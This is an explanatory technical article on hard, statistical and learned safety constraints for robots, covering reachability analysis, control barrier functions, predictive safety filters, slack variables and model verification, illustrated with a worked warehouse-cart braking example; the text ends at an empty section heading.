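# Hard, statistical and learned safety constraints in robots and other physical control systems

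## What a safety constraint says, and the three kinds

A safety constraint is a rule that limits how a machine may move or what situations it may get into. For example, a robot arm must slow down when a worker comes near, a drone must keep clear of buildings, and a driverless car must stay in its lane. Traditionally, engineers wrote these rules themselves, as limits the machine must never break. But controllers trained by machine learning seldom come with a proof of how they will behave, so their developers often settle for limits that hold on average or with high probability. Other rules are so hard to write down that researchers have an algorithm infer them from examples.

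A hard constraint is a limit that must hold at every moment, for every disturbance within stated bounds. A statistical constraint limits an average, a probability or a measure of the worst outcomes over a stated distribution of situations. A learned constraint is a limit whose content came from demonstrations, labels or a trained model instead of from an engineer. "Hard" and "statistical" describe how strong the guarantee is, while "learned" describes where the constraint came from, so a learned constraint can also be hard or statistical.

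### State, input, dynamics, disturbance

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines automatically, describes a machine in a few basic terms. The state, x, is the machine's condition at one instant, such as its position and speed. The input, u, is the controller's command, such as an acceleration. The dynamics, f, are the rule for how the command changes the state. A disturbance, w, is anything else that affects the outcome and that the controller does not choose, such as wind, a slippery floor or another person's movements. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) combines these in one equation, which gives the next state from the present state, the input and the disturbance: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where k counts time steps.

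A safety constraint is written as a function c(x, u) that assigns a number to each combination of state x and command u. The combination is allowed when c(x, u) ≤ 0. For example, if a cart must not exceed 2 metres per second, c is its speed minus 2. Some constraints depend only on the state, such as staying in a lane, and others only on the command, such as a motor's torque limit. Some papers use the opposite sign convention. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), for example, treats values of zero and above as allowed.

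### A cart that needs 1.4 metres to stop

A warehouse cart is driving down an aisle at 2 m/s. Its sensors and computer take 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes then slow it at 2 m/s². A person is standing still in the aisle, which is too narrow for the cart to steer around them. The cart's stopping distance is speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration), which is 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres. This textbook formula also appears in *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC* (2026), a paper on cooperative driving at intersections.

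Let d be the gap between the cart and the person, minus a thin margin, so that d = 0 is the last moment before contact. The harm is contact, so the constraint function is c = −d. The failure set contains the states with d below zero, in which the harm has already happened.

When the cart is at d = 1.2 m and still moving at 2 m/s, it has not failed yet, and c is well below zero. But it rolls 0.4 m before the brakes engage, which leaves 0.8 m for a stop that takes 1.0 m. It hits the person about 0.75 seconds after passing d = 1.2 m, at roughly 0.9 m/s, and no command can prevent it. This state belongs to the unsafe set, which consists of the states from which failure can no longer be ruled out, whatever the controller does. The unsafe set contains the failure set and is usually larger. Its technical name is the backward reachable tube, because it is computed by working backward from failure.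 For the cart, its edge is the curve d = 0.2v + v²/4, which gives 0.45 m at 1 m/s and 4.8 m at 4 m/s. The safe set lies beyond that edge, and some controller can keep the machine in it indefinitely.

So a controller that only checks whether c ≤ 0 now will detect the problem too late. Definitions of the unsafe set can cause a similar problem, because many have a time horizon. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), for example, defines its unsafe set, the tube, as the states from which the system cannot avoid failure within a given time. With a half-second horizon, the cart at 1.2 m would count as safe, because contact comes after three quarters of a second.

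The two sets also behave differently when conditions change. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that only the unsafe set depends on the dynamics. A heavy load on the cart doesn't change what counts as contact, but if it cuts the braking to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 1.4 m to 1.73 m. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a larger example of a robot near a person. Reaction time rises by 60 milliseconds, braking drops to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensor error grows by 10 cm. Together these changes increase the required separation by 0.956 m, to about 2.86 m, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of that increase. A robot at a measured 2.0 m is then 0.86 m too close under the same rule.

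The formula for factory robots in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) adds the distance a person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, using the 1.6 m/s walking speed from the standard ISO 13855. For the cart, that is 1.6 m/s × 1.2 s = 1.92 m, so the 1.4 m becomes 3.32 m plus a margin for measurement error. This ensures that the cart has stopped by the time the person reaches it, but the person can still walk into the stationary cart. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that specifications are often weakened in this way to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a collision does not count against the robot if others cause it and the robot cannot avoid it.

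Papers define failure differently. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on driver assistance in motor racing, uses "failure set" only for states that have already failed, such as a car off the track. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) says that failure states often include every state from which catastrophe is inevitable. The cart at 1.2 m is a failure only under the second definition, so the number of failures counted in a log can depend on which definition is used.

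### One rule, written three ways

"Do not hit people" becomes a hard constraint when we write it as c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 at every step k, for every disturbance wₖ within stated bounds. For the cart, the bounds might be a walking speed of up to 1.6 m/s and braking of at least 1.5 m/s². These bounds are part of the constraint, so a single violation within them refutes the claim that the cart satisfies it. A collision with someone who sprints out from behind a shelf, however bad, doesn't refute the claim, because a sprinter exceeds the assumed walking speed.

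Statistical constraints come in two common forms. A chance constraint requires c ≤ 0 with at least probability p, say 0.999, either at each step or over a whole run. An expected-cost constraint assigns a cost to bad events and keeps the average total per run below a limit. A single collision does not show that either constraint was violated. Both need a probability distribution instead of bounds, covering which aisles and shifts the robot works in and how people there tend to move.

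For the learned version, experienced workers might drive the cart by hand for a week while an algorithm records how close they come to people at each speed and fits a boundary ĉ(x, u) ≤ 0 to their behavior. This version is incomplete because it doesn't specify how reliably the cart must stay within the boundary. Someone still has to add "at every step" or "with probability 0.999", and the data don't determine which.

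### Three levels of safety

The usual ranking of safety constraints comes from the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021). At level III, the system is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint at all times. At level II, it satisfies the constraint with probability p, so level III is the case where p = 1. Level I only encourages the system to satisfy the constraint. The designer replaces c ≤ 0 with c ≤ ε, where ε is an allowed overshoot, and adds a penalty that grows with ε. Krasowski and colleagues similarly divide the field into hard guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and soft constraints, and add that hard guarantees require a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system.

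One machine can have constraints at different levels. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on the state may be soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and describes soft ones as suitable for exploration in simulation, preferences, and violations the machine can recover from.

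Brunke and colleagues classify expected-cost limits as level I, the weakest. The cart example shows why. Suppose each time step in contact with a person adds one unit of cost, and the limit is 0.01 units per run. A thousand runs may then contain ten steps of contact, whether those steps are spread over ten runs or all occur in one.

However, that classification understates what the cart's budget guarantees, because the cost counts steps with contact. A run with any contact contains at least one such step, so the probability of contact in a run cannot exceed the expected number of such steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to replace a limit on probability with a stricter limit on an average. The cart's budget therefore implies a level II guarantee that contact occurs in at most 1% of runs. The argument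 fails if the cost measures something else, such as a jerky ride, or if later steps count for less than earlier ones, as they do in much of machine learning.

Brunke and colleagues treat "learned" separately from the three levels. They split the dynamics, the constraints and the task objective each into a part known beforehand and a part learned from data. Any of these can be combined with any of the levels.

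### Strength against source

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and robotics has examples of each.

The safety constraint in the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied is hard and engineer-written. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot, and the robot stops whenever a person is inside the field. Cameras recorded where operators stood over several shifts, and software used the record to propose a smaller field, down from 1.744 m to 1.435 m in one cell. But every candidate field had to satisfy the separation formula, and a safety engineer reviewed the proposal before anyone adopted it. A camera error could therefore reduce productivity but could not weaken the protection.

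*ActSafeGuard* (2026) takes its limits from data, requiring a robot arm's positions and speeds to stay between the smallest and largest values in its training demonstrations at every step. Training on these demonstrations was not enough to keep the arm within the limits, even though the demonstrations all lie inside them by construction. Across four manipulation tasks, the control model π0.5 kept to the position limits in 51% of steps on average, and Fast-WAM did so in 23%. A strict limit therefore needs a mechanism that enforces it. Even strict enforcement does not show that the limits are the right ones, since a person can stand within the range of past motions.

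*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with robots trained by trial and error, including humanoids and drones. One of its formulations requires the robot to stay in a given safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Qadri and colleagues illustrate the last combination with an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain where it would flip over, a condition that is hard to specify by hand. The method they analyse infers a cost from safe demonstrations, then looks for a policy that keeps the expected total of that cost below a threshold.

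| | An engineer wrote the limit | The limit came from data |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Factory robot stops whenever a person is in the protective field: Bajrami and colleagues | Robot arm keeps within the positions and speeds of its training demonstrations at every step: *ActSafeGuard* |
| Statistical | Humanoid or drone stays in a given safe set for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ: *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Off-road vehicle keeps the average total of an inferred terrain cost below a threshold: Qadri and colleagues |

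The table excludes penalties with no stated limit, the loosest form of level I. Such a penalty may improve behaviour a good deal, but it provides no figure that a test could disprove.

### Which part was learned

People also say "learned safety" when the constraint is hand-written and another part of the system is learned from data. It helps to know which part was learned, because errors occur in different places depending on the answer.

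A system can also learn what to forbid. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) fits a function g so that every safe demonstration keeps g ≤ 0 throughout, while every simulated run that scores better on the task objective than the demonstration has g > 0 at least once. It assumes that a good demonstrator would have taken the better-scoring route if it had been allowed. If the fit is wrong, the robot may consistently follow the wrong rule.

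Learning the dynamics means estimating how the machine responds, while the safety rule stays the same. Suppose the cart's operator estimates from logged stops that it brakes at 2 m/s², but with today's load the true figure is 1.5. The cart starts to brake 1.4 m from the person but needs 1.73 m to stop, so it reaches the person at 1 m/s. The quality of the estimate also limits how strong a safety guarantee can be. According to the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, methods that bound the model's error can support constraints that hold in the worst case, while methods that give a probability distribution over the error usually support constraints that hold with a probability. If the operator is 95% sure that braking is at least 1.5 m/s², there is a 5% chance that a "hard" limit based on that figure assumes stronger braking than the cart has.

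The third candidate is the safety filter, a component that checks each proposed command and replaces or corrects it if it would take the machine out of the safe set. Computing the safe set exactly can take seconds to minutes even for simple robots, which is too slow for a machine that detects obstacles as it drives. Derajić therefore trains neural networks on solved examples to approximate it. The failure set is still written by hand, as a measured distance to obstacles. In most of the dissertation's designs, the network supplies only a correction for factors such as speed and heading, and the filter only ever subtracts this correction from the distance, so even a large network error cannot make a spot inside a detected obstacle count as safe. The network can still wrongly treat the cart at 1.2 m as safe, and the subtraction doesn't protect against obstacles that the sensors missed.

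## Hard constraints: keeping a machine inside a safe set at all times

To satisfy a hard constraint, a controller has to keep the machine in a safe set. Rejecting only the commands that lead straight into the failure set isn't enough, as the cart 1.2 m from a person showed.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls a set Ω safe if it contains no failure states and if, from every state x in Ω, some command u keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in Ω for every disturbance w within the stated bounds. This condition covers only one time step, but because the next state is also in Ω, the condition applies again there and at every later step. The controller therefore only has to check that each command keeps the machine in Ω.

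Some safe sets are easy to find. In a building where nothing else moves, a robot can avoid collisions forever by standing still, though Hsu and colleagues note that this may not satisfy some customers. It is harder to find a safe set large enough for the machine to do its work. Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set, a control barrier function describes a smaller one with a formula, and a predictive filter checks at every step that the machine still has a way to stay safe.

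### Reachability: a game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between two players. The controller chooses commands that keep the machine out of the failure set, and the disturbance pushes it toward that set. In an example from *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), one aircraft is the controller, another is the disturbance, and failure means coming within five miles of each other horizontally. The disturbance moves second, so it can respond to the controller's command. A hard guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for each command, even though a real disturbance such as wind doesn't respond to commands.

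The computation starts from a function g(x) that measures the distance to failure, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the cart, g is the gap. The value V(x) is the smallest g that will ever occur if both players play perfectly. Without a disturbance, it satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The first term is the current margin, and the second is the best margin the controller can secure from the next step onward. With a disturbance w, the second term becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over w of V(f(x, u, w)). V appears on both sides of the equation, so the computer starts with V = g on a grid of states and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass accounts for one more future step, and the computer stops when the values of V no longer change.

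Suppose the cart is 0.8 m from a person, moving at 2 m/s, and brakes at 2 m/s², ignoring its reaction delay for now. The initial value is the current gap, 0.8 m. With half-second steps, one step of full braking leaves the cart moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.05 m, so the first pass lowers the value to 0.05. Another step of braking would bring it to rest at −0.2 m, so the second pass gives −0.2, and later passes change nothing. The state is unsafe even though the gap is still positive. For any gap and speed v, the result is the gap that remains once the cart has stopped, V = gap − v²/(2b), where b is the braking deceleration.

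Taking the minimum with g(x) matters for machines that don't stop. Without it, the computation would account only for where the machine is at the end of the time horizon, so an aircraft that flew through the forbidden zone and out the other side would count as safe. Bansal and colleagues call the result without the minimum a backward reachable set and the result with it, which a safety constraint requires, a backward reachable tube.

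The safe set consists of all states with V ≥ 0, and the solution also provides a controller that applies the command maximising the worst-case V. Hsu and colleagues combine the set and this controller into a safety filter. The filter passes the main controller's command if V stays non-negative under every disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the maximising command. This safe set is the largest possible, so no filter with the same guarantee can allow more. However, if the main controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the set, the filter alternates between that controller's commands and emergency manoeuvres, and the machine moves jerkily.

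The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 51 points per variable, three variables need about 133,000 cells, four need 6.8 million and six need 17.6 billion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. For a long time engineers computed the tube in advance, often over minutes or hours, and the robot looked up the answers while running. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) cut the computation time to 9 milliseconds for a three-variable pursuit problem on one workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. The finer grid is nearly seven times too slow for a controller that runs 30 times a second.

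This speed could matter a great deal for simple vehicles, because a cart could recompute its safe set when the floor gets wet instead of using one computed for a dry floor. Weekly and Bayen say the most direct test of their idea would be to compare a filter that recomputes its safe set with a precomputed one on the same robot, which they have not yet done. They also warn that low-precision arithmetic can misclassify states in a thin band along the edge of the tube, so a filter should keep a margin there. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so exact grid methods remain far out of reach for a walking robot with dozens of them.

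### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h(x), avoids the grid. It is non-negative on the safe set, and the controller must choose commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h = 0 and may not fall at all. In between, h can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. According to Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, earlier versions required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. That is needlessly strict, because it forbids the machine to move closer to the edge even when it is far away. For h to be valid, some available command must satisfy the condition in every state of the safe set.

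For the cart, still ignoring the delay, a suitable function is the gap minus the braking distance:

h = gap − v²/(2b).

The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate a, the commanded acceleration. So ḣ = −v − va/b. Inserting this into ḣ ≥ −αh and dividing by v gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and a gap of 2 m, h is 1 m. With α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is −1 m/s², so the cart must brake at at least half strength. With α = 2 per second, the limit is 0, so the cart may keep its speed but not accelerate. At h = 0, the limit is −b, or full braking, for every α.

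α determines when the cart starts to brake and how suddenly. At 2 m/s, the cart starts braking 3 m from the person with α = 1, 2 m with α = 2, and 1.2 m with α = 10. A large α lets the cart work at full speed for longer, but the cart then brakes hard with little room for error. A small α makes the ride smoother but slower.

The control rate also limits α. Hsu and colleagues require α to be less than 1/Δt, where Δt is the time between commands, and even then they neglect small errors from motion between commands. With a new command every 0.2 seconds, α must be below 5. If α is 10, a command to hold the cart's speed at a gap of 1.2 m, where h = 0.2, satisfies the formula when the computer calculates it. By the next command the gap is 0.8 m, but the cart needs 1.0 m to stop, so h has dropped to −0.2.

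The gap alone would not work as a barrier function. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition would not restrict the controller's command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a requirement that h have "relative degree" one, meaning that the command must appear in the first derivative of h. The braking term solves the problem for the cart. Ames and colleagues use the same construction to keep a car in its lane. Their h is the distance to the sideways limit, 0.9 m from the lane centre, minus the distance the car needs to stop drifting.

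With a valid h, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one. For the cart, it takes the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit. For a machine with many motors, it solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that minimises the squared distance from the proposed command under linear constraints. Computers can solve these quickly, and Ames and colleagues report controllers of this form running at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

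Finding the barrier function h is the hard part. The cart's h equals the value V from the reachability game, and Hsu and colleagues note that V is always a valid barrier function where it is smooth enough. But obtaining V would require the grid computation first. No general method exists for finding h for complicated robots, so designers often build it from simple distances and compensate for the simplification. In simulations for *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a humanoid's left hand passed more than 5 cm into its own torso without the filter. With a filter designed to tolerate model errors, the distance between hand and torso stayed positive throughout.

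### Predictive and backup filters

A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for a large safe set. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe the procedure:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts the state one step later.
3. From there, it searches for a backup plan, a sequence of commands that obeys every constraint and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still.
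4. If a plan exists, the machine executes the proposed command. If not, the filter chooses the closest command that does leave a plan.

If the search finds no plan, the machine keeps following the plan from the previous step. That plan is still valid because the machine has executed only the first command and can stay at rest after the last one. So if a plan exists when the machine starts, one exists at every later step.

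The simplest version always uses the same backup policy, such as full braking, without any search. Suppose the cart gets a new command every 0.2 seconds and is moving at 2 m/s toward a person 1.5 m away. The main controller sends a command to keep going. One step later the gap would be 1.1 m, and the cart could still stop in 1.0 m, so the filter allows the command. At 1.1 m the controller sends the same command, which would leave 0.7 m, too little to stop in. The filter brakes instead, and the cart stops 0.1 m from the person.

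A better backup gives the main controller more freedom. If the backup braked at only 1 m/s², it would need 2.0 m to stop from 2 m/s, and the filter would not let the cart hold that speed at any gap below 2.4 m. The cart could still brake as hard as before, but the filter's safety check relies only on the backup's braking.

This argument also requires the prediction to be exact. Wabersich and colleagues assume perfectly known dynamics and no noise in their introductory version. Their main method allows uncertainty and gives a guarantee with a stated probability, so its constraint is statistical. To keep the constraint hard, a filter can predict a "tube" that contains every state a bounded disturbance could produce and require the whole tube to avoid failure. Brunke and colleagues explain a common shortcut in which the planner uses a single predicted path but tightens the constraints by the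 width of the tube, so the real machine satisfies the original constraints wherever it is in the tube.

Backup filters can also work in places the robot has not seen yet. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, a robot explores an unmapped building in which nothing else moves. The robot treats space as free only after its sensors have confirmed that it is, and the filter rejects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within the confirmed space. This keeps the robot from hitting an unseen wall around a corner, but it has to slow down at every corner.

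Engineers have recently put such filters on legged robots. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses one to keep a four-legged Unitree Go2 from stepping on objects such as phones and cables. Simulating possible futures takes up most of the computation, which can make a predictive filter slow to react. *Layered Safety* (2026) tested a predictive filter on a Go2 in a dynamic collision-avoidance task, and the filter failed all ten trials because of its low control rate. Combining it with a faster barrier-function filter gave the highest success rates when people rolled dodgeballs at the Go2 and a yoga ball at a humanoid.

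### What the guarantee assumes

All three methods prove only that the machine never fails if it starts in the safe set and everything stays within the stated bounds. On a wet floor where the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², its stopping distance, including the 0.2-second delay, increases from 1.4 m to 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m. A filter designed for dry floors therefore guarantees nothing there. The guarantee is also lost if the filter was designed for people who stand still and someone walks towards the cart.

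Such a failure can be hard to notice. Suppose the barrier filter with α = 2 runs on the wet floor but still uses b = 2, and ignore the delay again. It lets the cart keep its speed of 2 m/s until the gap is 2 m, which is exactly the distance the cart needs to stop on the wet floor. The filter then commands gentle braking at first and later more than the floor allows, so the cart hits the person at about 0.8 m/s. Because the filter's h stays positive until the gap is down to 0.34 m, the log records the constraint as satisfied for a full second after the collision has become unavoidable.

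With α = 1, the cart starts braking earlier and avoids the collision. If the main controller keeps commanding forward motion, the cart approaches the person ever more slowly without touching them. A cautious setting can thus hide a wrong assumption, but when the cart starts at 3 m/s, the same filter also fails and the cart again hits the person at roughly 0.8 m/s.

A hard constraint therefore means little without its assumptions, so the specification should state at least the six in this table. The distances are for the cart at 2 m/s and include the delay.

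| Assumption | Example for the cart | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound | The floor is level | A 2% downhill slope takes about 0.2 m/s² off the braking and lengthens the stop from 1.4 m to 1.51 m |
| Actuator limits | The brakes deliver 2 m/s² with any permitted load | At 1 m/s² the stop takes 2.4 m |
| Sensing error | The speed reading is exact | If the true speed is 2.1 m/s, the stop takes 1.52 m |
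| Sampling time | The cart reacts within 0.2 seconds | Every further 0.1 seconds adds 0.2 m |
| Behaviour of others | People stand still | A person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s raises the required gap to 3.32 m, and one running at 3 m/s raises it to 5.0 m |
| Existence of a safe command | The cart sees every person before the gap falls below the stopping distance | If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead, the cart is already outside its safe set |

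The behaviour of others is the most difficult of these. If a person may keep walking towards the cart indefinitely and the cart cannot back away, no safe set exists, because the person eventually reaches even a stationary cart. The 3.32 m figure therefore depends on the weaker "passive" rule from earlier, under which a collision with a stationary cart is not a violation. Whoever writes the specification has to choose this rule, because it cannot be derived by calculation.

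Hsu and colleagues argue that a formal guarantee states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures, and that those conditions define the system's operating domain. They are answering critics who sometimes object that formal guarantees aim at absolute safety, which nobody can deliver. Their reply is right about the mathematics, but engineers must still show that the real machine meets the conditions. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, says that turning analytical guarantees into practical ones is very difficult, and that engineers typically set safety margins by experience or rule of thumb.

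Theory gives designers some guidance on how large a margin they need. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that a barrier controller designed without accounting for disturbances can still keep the machine inside a relaxed, larger version of the safe set when a disturbance occurs. Designers can therefore draw the original set some distance away from the real danger. Derajić used such a buffer on a delivery robot with a learned barrier function. In one run past pedestrians, the robot avoided a collision because the buffer separated the barrier's zero level from physical contact. The filter soon returned the barrier function to a positive value.

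### When no command satisfies every constraint

A filter can only choose a safe command if one exists. In their first design for adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues required a car to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front and put no limit on the wheel force. In simulation the car kept its distance, but it exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration to do so. They then used the permitted braking force to derive a second barrier function, which defines a smaller safe set. From any state in that set, the car can keep its distance without exceeding the force limit. Chen, Molnar and Orosz (2025) did similar work for connected cars and also accounted for lag in the car's response.

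Two reasonable constraints can conflict. Suppose the warehouse cart carries a tall load that tips over if the cart brakes harder than 1 m/s². At 2 m/s and a gap of 1.2 m, the barrier function with α = 1 and b = 2 requires a ≤ −1.8 m/s², but keeping the load upright requires a ≥ −1 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both, so the quadratic program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

For some systems, designers can rule this out in advance. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for machines with linear dynamics. The tests identify the region where a solution always exists, as well as conflicts that no choice of gain, the counterpart of α, can remove. The cart should compute h with b = 1 whenever it carries a tall load, so that it starts braking early enough. The problem is harder for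 nonlinear and learned systems, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists feasibility among the open problems of barrier methods.

A common workaround is to add a slack variable, δ, the same device as the allowed overshoot in Brunke and colleagues' level I. The cart's condition becomes a ≤ −1.8 + δ, and the objective penalises large values of δ. The program then always has a solution. With the tall load, the solver returns a = −1 and δ = 0.8, with a success status. But the cart needs 2 m to stop and has only 1.2 m, so it hits the person at about 1.3 m/s.

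Slack can also weaken a constraint when nothing conflicts with it. Without the tall load, if the main controller proposes a = 0 and the optimiser minimises a² + 10δ², the solution is a = −1.64 and δ = 0.16, although the cart could have braked at the required 1.8 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, where the required braking is 2 m/s², the cart brakes at 1.82 and leaves the set. A penalty proportional to δ avoids this if its weight is large enough (3.6 or more in the first case), because the optimiser then uses slack only when it can't satisfy the constraint otherwise. The constraint can still be violated in those situations, which are the ones where it matters most.

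Slack has legitimate uses. Ames and colleagues put it on the performance goal, so their car may miss its target speed but must keep its following distance. If a collision is unavoidable, slack on the safety constraint lets the program command maximum braking, which is better than failing without returning a command. Slack is a problem when the specification calls a constraint hard but the code relaxes it with a slack variable. Anyone checking such a system should look for slack variables in the code and for a record of every time one was above zero.

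### The cost in caution, and minimally invasive filters

A hard constraint has to allow for the worst case even when nothing is wrong. With a person standing 2 m away, the cart may drive at up to 2.46 m/s if the constraint only has to cover a person who stays still. If it also has to cover a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s, the limit drops to 1.27 m/s. In a busy aisle, this would roughly halve the cart's speed, even if nobody ever walks towards it.

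In the extreme case, a robot finds no move it can prove safe and stays where it is, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap to merge into moderately busy traffic. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) describes how barrier filters can also leave a robot stuck by creating resting points and repeating cycles that the original controller did not have. For example, a robot whose goal is directly behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar because the safe command closest to the controller's original command is to stand still.

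The usual reply is that a filter can be minimally invasive. In principle, a filter based on the largest safe set overrides only commands that would immediately take the machine out of that set, so it doesn't reduce the performance of a good main controller. *Safety with Agency* applies this idea to a human racing driver, using a filter that changes the driver's actions as little as possible.

This reply is correct, but "minimal" depends on the safe set the filter uses. If that set is small, even the smallest change that keeps the machine inside it may be large. People also don't always want the least interference. If we ignore the delay, the least restrictive filter for the cart does nothing until the gap is 1.0 m and then brakes at full strength, which few people in the aisle would like. Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of correcting unsafe commands on a simulated pendulum and a simulated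 quadrotor drone. All of them kept the machine safe, but replacing an unsafe command altogether gave better average performance than moving it to the nearest safe one.

Some of the caution comes from designing the filter without considering the task. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 had to jump across a 25 cm gap. In simulation, it rarely completed the jump with a filter designed only to avoid failure. It succeeded significantly more often with a filter also designed to get it across and keep it safe after landing, and the real robot made the jump with this second filter too.

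## Testing a hard constraint: proofs, searches for violations and failure rates

One violation within the stated bounds shows that a system doesn't meet a hard constraint, but no number of runs without a violation proves that it does. Even if the warehouse cart has stopped in time for 10,000 people, the next person may approach in a way that none of them did. Engineers can prove that a mathematical model of the cart meets the constraint in every case, but they need other evidence that the real cart behaves like the model and that its sensors, computer and brakes keep working.

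### Proving the constraint for a model

For a barrier function h, a proof must show that every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh. There are infinitely many such states, but for the cart without its reaction delay, one line of algebra proves it for all of them. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so ḣ = 0, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0.

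Real controllers act in steps, so the condition limits the share of h that the machine may lose in one step. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that someone checking the condition need not use the designer's α. Any share between 0 and 1 works, because h still cannot become negative.

For more complicated machines, engineers use a computer to do the algebra. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) describes one method, which is to write an expression as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1, so it can never be negative. Another method uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. Engineers use it to search for a safe state in which no command meets the barrier condition. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such state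 exists and the proof is complete. Otherwise it can return a counterexample. Suppose the cart's h assumes braking of 2 m/s² but worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². The solver could then return the state with v = 2 m/s and h = 0, where h falls at 0.5 m/s even under full braking.

Such checks can be quick for small systems. In *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), a sum-of-squares check of a robot arm with a flexible link took 9.5 seconds, and an SMT check of a small neural-network barrier for the same arm took 5.4 seconds. In another example, the sum-of-squares check took 11 seconds and the SMT check took 247. Raising the polynomial degree from 2 to 4 increased that sum-of-squares problem from 870 parameters to 16,360, and the paper lists no run time for the larger version.

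### From the model to the machine

The proof is about a model of the cart, so it applies to the real cart only if the model allows for everything the cart does, a property researchers call reachset conformance. If someone disconnected the brakes, the proof would still be valid for the model but would no longer apply to the cart. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as conformant if, at every time step of every possible test, the set of outputs the model can reach contains the set the machine can reach. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that if the model's set also stays clear of the failure set, the machine is safe too.

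Suppose the cart's operator logs 50 stops, with decelerations between 1.9 and 2.2 m/s². A model with a fixed deceleration of 2.0 m/s² is not conformant, because some stops were weaker. A model that allows anything from 1.9 to 2.2 m/s² covers all 50, but the proof must then use 1.9, which lengthens the stopping distance from 1.40 m to 1.45 m. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) applies this method to two three-jointed robots that touch objects, fitting a simple model together with the uncertainty needed to enclose every recorded movement.

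*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that engineers can check a model's conformance only for the samples they have recorded and cannot prove it in general. A model that matches 50 recorded stops of the cart might not match the 51st if the floor is wet. Even a correct proof therefore depends on a finite set of measurements when engineers apply it to a real machine.

### Searching for a violation

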